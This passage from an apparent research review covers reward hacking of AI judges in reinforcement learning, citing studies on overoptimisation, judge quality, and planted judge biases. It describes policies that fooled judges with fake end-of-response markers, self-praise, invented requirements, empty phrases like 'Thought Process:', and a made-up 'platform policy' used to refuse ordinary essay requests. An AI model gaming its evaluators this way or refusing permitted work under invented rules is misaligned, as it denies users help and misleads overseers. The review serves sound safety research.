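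Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the judge any faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very weak by current standards.

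### Reinforcement learning, best-of-N and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and also to pass the point where that score peaked. Under best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

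The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the scores but later reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score. For a given judge, the proxy score may therefore be a better measure of how hard a developer has optimised.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle nearer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

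Liu and colleagues later found something similar with much newer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, both without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking appeared in every run. This agrees with the worked example in the previous section, where the penalty did little to stop a shift towards answers that the starting policy already gave.

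Besides stopping early, a developer can replace the judge during training. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages and trains a new judge on fresh labels at each stage. If the constants stay the same throughout, the final gold score is higher by β × d × ln k than with a single judge. The new judges recover some of the score lost to the β term, but they do not reduce selection for noise.

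### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of judge size. Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for it. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest possible gain in the gold score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The two terms come from separate limits on how much a policy can gain, and the smaller limit is the one that binds. Suppose that the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution. A policy that has moved K nats from its starting point can have gained at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good its judge. The other limit comes from the labels, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give the judge no information about the rest. Even choosing the best of those answers every time would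 gain only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations.

In practice, a developer should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A policy that moves less misses some of the possible improvement. Moving further can raise the proxy score but not the gold score, because the labels hold no more information about which answers are better. For best-of-N, where the divergence is close to ln N − 1, the rule allows N to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. A developer who found by testing that N = 50 works best with 10,000 comparisons could try N = 100 with 20,000. In reinforcement learning, the same doubling of the data allows only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

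The returns on data are small too. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%, and doubling that number raises it by less than 3%.

The full rule uses log(pM), where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This could matter for refusals. If only one in a hundred of a general-purpose judge's comparisons tells it anything about harmful requests, the justified divergence on those requests is lower by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A single KL limit for all prompts might then be reasonable for ordinary questions and much too loose for dangerous ones. (Aouad and colleagues do not discuss safety training, and nobody knows p for a real judge.)

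To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The training data had 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 user prompts. For each trained judge, they looked for the N that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

For the smallest judge, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. This is clear evidence for very slow growth, but it hardly separates the proposed rule from growth in proportion to log M, which explained 99.0%. For the two larger judges, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin when the labels were free of noise. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The fit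 was then somewhat looser, and log M did very slightly better for the smallest judge.

These fits concern the height of the peak. The advice about how far to optimise is based mainly on the theory, which assumes normally distributed scores, but the gold scores were skewed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The experiments also used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy. The test answers came from the same model as the answers in the judge's training data, so the judge never scored the unfamiliar kinds of answer that a long training run can produce.

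### Reasoning judges and the failure of agreement tests

Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then had the gold judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

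Every judge that scored without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the collapse. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising until the end of training.

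A developer could not have predicted this from the usual test of a judge, which measures how well the judge agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. The table shows agreement with the gold judge, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring criteria | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
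| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while a judge with lower agreement than either 14B judge did not. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point, but only one of them led to reward hacking. Agreement on a fixed set of answers measures how a judge handles answers that existed before training, but not how it handles those a policy will find while optimising against it.

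Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained judges of 8 billion parameters on reasoning of different lengths. The judge trained on the shortest reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens (fragments of text), led to the worst reward hacking. Reasoning that averaged 200 tokens gave better policies, but reasoning that averaged 982 tokens gave the best policies on average. With the smallest judge, of 1.7 billion parameters, policies reached a higher peak when the judge reasoned than when it did not, but they declined afterwards in both cases.

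The policies trained with reasoning judges received high gold scores on both training prompts and new prompts. Based on these scores alone, reasoning judges appear to work well, and the policies appear to have become much better.

### Refusals under an invented policy

The gold scores, however, climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that the policy was refusing ordinary requests.

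In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The trained model replied that it could not help with writing of any kind "per platform policy" and offered help with research or study tips. It then wrote an end-of-response marker and a comment that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Next, it wrote out the supposed platform policy, which banned essays, personal development plans and advice on which habits to change. It ended by repeatedly asserting that the request was forbidden and the refusal was correct.

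No such policy existed, but the gold judge treated it as genuine and gave the answer a 9, on the grounds that the essay was disallowed and the refusal therefore correct. Its instructions were to check for answers written to obtain a high score and mark them as very poor, but it found "no adversarial content". Liu and colleagues had added that rule because earlier models had used similar tricks. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this exact pattern, and the gold judge still did not detect it. They inspected more than 100 of the model's answers, and all of them used the same approach.

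The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which one model compares answers with those of a baseline model. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and a little below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on a harder set of software, mathematics and similar problems. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting policy.

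In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder set, almost level with o3. Its answers contained false end-of-file markers, a lot of self-praise, and requirements the user had never stated, which the policy's answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the competing answer down.

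An 8-billion-parameter model found these manipulations by trial and error, although Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to attempt them. The case also bears on refusal training. The training prompts were general instructions, and the judge was told to put carrying out the request ahead of harmlessness, yet the policy ended up refusing to write an essay about good habits because a refusal that cited a rule got a high score. A judge in safety training has much more reason to reward refusals. If it accepts a made-up rule as a justification, the policy could score well on harmless prompts simply by refusing them.

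### When the gold judge shares the trained judge's weaknesses

The gold scores may have been high partly because the reasoning judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes, and a policy that finds such a mistake raises both scores. The reasoning judges that had not seen the gold judge's reasoning had different weaknesses, so when policies exploited them, the gold score fell and exposed the problem. On this reading, the judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning were no safer to optimise against, and the gold judge could not detect the damage. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which suggests that other models share the weakness.

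A study of creative writing gives this reading some indirect support. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict, without reasoning, which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They then trained smaller judges on its labels, some with reasoning and some without. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories and a smaller judge chose the better one.

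The reasoning judges agreed better with the gold judge on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the gold judge gave a higher rating to the policy trained by the judge without reasoning. This is the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. In both studies, though, the judges that did best had learned to produce the same kind of output as the gold judge, either reasoning or a bare verdict. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that their gold judge and the judges without reasoning may share preferences inherited from their original models, which would explain part of the advantage. When a different, larger model compared the best stories from the two groups, those from policies trained by judges without reasoning won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to what chance would produce.

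Another reason for caution is that a judge that sees one or two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across a policy's stories. In one of the settings where the gold judge clearly favoured the policy trained without reasoning, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, while that of a policy half that size peaked at around step 320. This may mean that larger policies learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would contradict Gao and colleagues' result, but each curve comes from a single run.

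A fall in the gold score is more informative than a rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks policies with two judges from different model families, points out that a constant bias in either judge shifts its whole curve up or down. Such a bias cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so a growing gap between the two scores is good evidence of reward hacking even if the gold judge is somewhat biased. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, the gold judge's error grew as the policy learned to exploit it, and no gap appeared because both scores rose.

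Using several gold judges from different companies makes a shared weakness less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policy answered medical and scientific questions, and the training judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The panel checked the same criteria but did not supply labels for training.

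With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the proxy score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the training judge newly counted as satisfied. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, this share did not grow, staying between 15% and 21%.

The panel also missed some faults because of its criteria. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including a piece of information, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, even when the training judge was the stronger one. Strong judges given no criteria preferred the original model and found the trained one less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. A gold judge can therefore be misleading because of its instructions as well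 as its underlying model. In refusal training, a panel that applied a written safety policy would overlook whatever the policy omitted.

Using human raters instead does not fully solve the problem either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that ordinary training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the experimenters instead rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. They could measure correctness separately from approval because the questions had known answers and the programs had tests.

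## Experiments on questions with known answers

When a question has one correct answer, experimenters can measure the true objective directly, without a gold judge. They train the policy on the judge's score alone, then check the results against the answer key to find every wrong answer that the judge accepted.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone with an answer key would normally use it as the reward. Mathematics in these experiments stands in for tasks that have no key. In their single-judge runs, which they compare with a form of debate, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

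Many of these experiments use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic and ends in a single number. Cobbe and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions and used it for best-of-N selection. Accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the judge scored highly.

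### Acceptance rises while accuracy does not

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without the answer key, and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "yes" was than "no". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty.

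The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of 200 new problems before training. Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depth of hacking measures how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, on a scale where 0 is its starting level and 1 means it accepts all of them.

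| Judge | Judge quality at start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
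| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

With the 3B Qwen judge, a developer without the answer key would have seen the acceptance rate rise from 57% to 91%, with no sign that accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%. The larger policy's accuracy started at 61% and finished at 61% under the best judge and 43% under the 1.5B Qwen judge. Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 pairs gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any stage.

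Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, to test whether accuracy had stayed flat because the training method was too weak to teach these models anything. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 new problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge had kept that policy from improving. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The judges may therefore not be the reason it failed to improve, but they probably caused the steep falls in the table, because it finished at 32% when the key was the reward.

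Accuracy looked better on the answers the policy gave during training, where it rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, by 23 points in one case. But in training the policy picked each fragment of text at random according to its probabilities, whereas the test always took the most probable one. In the four pairs that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy giving its most probable answer more consistently. The same happened early on when the answer key was the reward.

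In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy. It then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the best of the eight, scored this solution 0.82.

Most of the accepted errors looked similarly ordinary. Of 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key, 127 first went wrong in the plan for solving the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. These answers were mostly shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so padding doesn't explain why the judges accepted them. The policies also wrote answers like these before training, and the judges accepted some of them. Training made these errors more common, much as it did the hybrid answers in the worked example.

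### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

Across the 12 pairs, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality, so policies exploited better judges less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and the real uncertainty is larger because several pairs share a judge or a policy. Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

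This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a judge's agreement with trusted labels did not predict reward hacking. One difference is that Wang's judges were all general-purpose models with the same short instructions, whereas Liu and colleagues compared judges that had learned to judge in different ways. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that fine-tuning a judge made it more accurate on a fixed test but easier to exploit in training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that, on medical, legal and financial questions, agreement with stronger judges helped identify very weak judges but not the best one. A quality score on a fixed test may therefore be useful mainly for comparing judges of the same type.

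A rival explanation is that hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. If so, a judge that works well today will become unsafe as policies improve.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the size gap between judge and policy determines how quickly hacking develops. If it does, a judge with a larger size advantage should last at least as long as one with a smaller advantage. In the first comparison, the depth of hacking reached 0.5 after about 26 steps when the judge was 6.3 times the size of the policy, and after about 90 steps when it was 4.9 times the size. In the second, it took 19 steps with the larger gap and 37 with the smaller.

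Two comparisons count against the gap explanation, but the full set of 12 pairs cannot confidently separate the effect of the gap from that of judge quality. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's quality and the policy's starting accuracy, and there were only two policies, so the gap and judge quality largely rise and fall together.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%), so the experiment is little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policy, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. In their runs, hacking happened faster when the judge was weaker.

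### Errors that other judges also accept

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play, with the model judging its own answers. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and accepted or rejected them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a terse format that prevented the model from reasoning before it answered.

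On the full GSM8K test set, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou kept the original model fixed as the judge on a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the rise was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. With the answer key as the reward, the judge's pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

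The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot be larger than 100% minus the accuracy, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. In the main experiment that limit was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, which limited the gap to 16 points, and the gap was 8.6. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so a small gap does not show that a judge is reliable.

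The new errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. Zhou then combined the original Qwen judge with the Llama and Gemma judges in a strict panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

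The panel failed partly because its members made the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, reports that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes. But each member was also so lax by this stage that, even if their errors had been independent, the three would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%, with no change in accuracy.

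Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges only partly fooled it. Results can also vary between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed clear hacking and two showed none.

Best-of-N selection produced a similar result without training. For each of 120 programming problems, a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs and then acted as the judge to choose one. Selecting from 16 programs instead of taking a single one raised the share that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and this true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points.

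### A reward that withholds the policy's answer

Zhou also tested a reward in which the judge never sees the policy's answer. The judge solves the problem itself, and the policy gets the reward only if the two final answers match.

A wrong answer can then earn the reward only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%. It accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, because two mistaken solutions rarely end in the same number. It accepted 97% of correct answers.

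Letting the judge see the policy's answer was not harmful in itself. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution while checking the policy's answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

When used as the training reward, the hidden-answer method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

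These conditions were unusually favourable. The same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but only about 20% as the policy, because the policy had to use the restricted format. The judge's solutions were almost as good as an answer key, which a developer is unlikely to have for questions at the limit of what current models can do. If the same questions are hard for both the judge and the policy, the judge's error rate on them is also above its average, which raises the ceiling.

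In a related test on the programming problems, writing a solution first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. In the runs with the Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of its advantage there may have come from the extra room to reason.

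### A collapse into empty phrases

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a very different failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on 30,000 questions, using a small KL penalty and a judge ten times the policy's size. The judge saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's final answer matched it.

During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave it 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

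The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on judges from several companies. Across five sets of questions, the judge from the collapsed run accepted 67% of them on average, compared with 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Within the Qwen family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more of them than judges with 7 and 14 billion.

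Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare that solution with the reference, overlooking what the policy wrote. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the 72B judge's error rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation. Having the judge solve the problem first helped in Zhou's experiment because the judge's answer then had to match the policy's.

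The flaw was fairly easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, even though the training data did not include the test phrases. On ordinary answers, one of them agreed with GPT-4o as closely as a judge trained without the extra examples.

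Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw a similar collapse with their fine-tuned judge, which also had the answer key. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The reward jumped, while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers fell steeply towards the end. Before fine-tuning, the judge model also accepted more than 20% of such answers in direct tests, but the policy did not exploit this weakness during training. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that the policy does not exploit in a particular run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, which flaws a policy will exploit.

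### Empty strings and plausible errors compared

Empty answers are disastrous but easy to notice by reading a handful of them. A sudden change in length or KL divergence would also reveal them. They are a case of extremal Goodhart, and examples of the empty phrases can teach a judge to reject them.

Plausible errors are harder to detect because they look like the policy's normal output. Someone has to check each step to find the wrong sum, and the errors contain no telltale phrase to add to the judge's training data. To reject them, the judge must be able to tell whether the answer to that particular question is correct.

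Whether the judge sees the answer key may affect which failure appears. A judge with the key can reject a wrong number by comparing the two, so the policy can mostly exploit only cases in which the judge fails to read the answer properly. A judge without the key often accepts a fluent wrong solution, so the policy can often earn reward without a stranger trick. The length of training may matter too. Wang saw no tricks based on special symbols, but those runs lasted at most 250 steps, far fewer than Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy took to find its trick.

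### What carries over to safety training

In safety training, a developer can see how often the judge accepts the model's answers but not how often those answers are correct. No one can repeat Wang's control run with a perfect reward either, so it is harder to separate the judge's effect from the training method's.

The flat accuracy is less likely to carry over to safety training. A small model can't improve at arithmetic just because training rewards it, but almost any model can refuse harmful requests. Early training should therefore bring real improvement in how the model handles those requests, as in the worked example.

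Zhou's ceiling still applies afterwards. If a policy already refuses 95% of harmful requests correctly, the judge's pass rate on those requests can exceed the true rate by at most five points. The difference could therefore be small even if the judge passes most of the remaining harmful answers.

A collapse in safety training would also be harder to detect than one in mathematics, where a reply of "Thought Process:" is always wrong. A policy that had collapsed into a stock refusal would often be responding acceptably to harmful requests, so only its responses to harmless requests would reveal the collapse.

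In safety training, the nearest equivalent to the wrong sum is an answer that sounds responsible but includes a detail that makes it dangerous. This can be harder to spot than a mistake in adding 5, 8 and 28, because recognising the dangerous detail in an answer about chemistry, for example, may take an expert.

Zhou's alternative reward could carry over in part. A judge could decide from the request alone whether a refusal is appropriate, and only then read the answer. This might have helped against the invented platform policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the judge would have decided before reading the excuse that the essay request should be answered. It would not help the judge decide whether a partial answer gives away too much. Acceptable partial answers can take many forms, so the judge cannot check one by matching it against its own, and Zhou leaves such open-ended answers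 to future work.

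## Experiments that control the judge's errors

Two judges usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing the policies trained against them does not show which flaw caused the harm. Some experimenters therefore add a known error to an otherwise reliable judge, or change how often the policy gives a certain kind of answer, and keep everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from that change.

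### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with an exact checker as the judge. They added one error at a time to the checker and then measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums. Before training, the Qwen model answered 21% correctly and the OLMo model 16%.

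| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
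| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage because correct answers still received more reward on average than wrong ones. If a judge accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones, the average reward is *a* for wrong answers and 1 − *b* for correct ones, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. If the judge accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, the difference falls from 1 to 0.5 but stays positive.

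*Checking the Checkers* reviews a theory that predicts slower learning while the difference is positive, no learning at zero, and collapse below zero. Real models do not always follow it. In one set of experiments in the review, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the wrong reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after error-free training. A Llama model collapsed with the wrong reward on 30% of the questions, although the difference was still 0.4.

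When the judge's errors follow a pattern, a policy can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers them. Avoiding a trigger was usually easy. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at arithmetic. False acceptances were much more harmful, and the amount of harm depended on what the model wrote along with the trigger. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word before their ordinary working, while models rewarded for "python" wrote a program and then made up its output.

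Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word phrases, training a separate OLMo model for each. Frequent phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers led to collapse. Phrases that appeared mostly in correct answers led to a plateau, because the policy soon earned the reward whether or not it solved the sum. Less frequent phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

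The judge's error rate at the start of training did not fully explain these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer gave a lower initial error rate than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. A flaw can also leave a policy unaffected. Another Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. The original two models did not exploit the flaw either when the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, since correct answers earned the reward every time.

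The planted errors in these experiments are simple, and the judge is a program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts them with the errors that come with a deployed set of software tests. Egashira and colleagues expect real judges to have several interacting flaws that depend on the question as well as the answer.

### Planted biases in a language-model judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge that scores open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave each answer a normal score between 0 and 1. The same model then checked for one chosen feature, and answers that had it received a bonus of 0.5. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the total. The experimenters recorded the normal score separately,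 so they could see when the total rose but the normal score did not.

The experiments tested four biases on two sets of requests, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, at very different times. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

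| Requests | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| General | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of requests, the policy exploited features sooner if they tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features along with the good answers, so they become more common and the policy has more chances to earn the bonus. In refusal training, offers of safer help probably appear mostly in good refusals, so if a judge overrated them, the policy would probably exploit the error early.

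The two biases that the policy never exploited were friendly closings on general instructions and the fixed format on medical questions. Both features were rare in those settings, and Wang and colleagues think that the policy might have found them with longer training.

Once hacking began, most features became common within about 100 steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly, probably because it was harder to write. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster. For the specific words on medical questions, though, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133.

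On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the self-praise bonus, its score fell to 36.1. The biases towards specific words and friendly closings left the score slightly above 42.8, so a developer without the comparison run might have considered the training a small success. Scores on a general benchmark fell only slightly in some of these runs, perhaps because that benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to the same features.

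The normal score comes from another model, so it may also be wrong. Two of the researchers scored a small sample by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by about 0.1 on average. Six cases with one small policy are also too few to firmly establish the link with the odds ratio.

### Exposure and the flaw a policy exploits first

Both experiments suggest that a flaw matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin turned this into a prediction that a developer can calculate before training. They define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step.

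The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges compared its answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. The study covered 14 types of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace, "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. To measure the judges' errors, the researchers submitted an example of each type as the answer to 471 problems.

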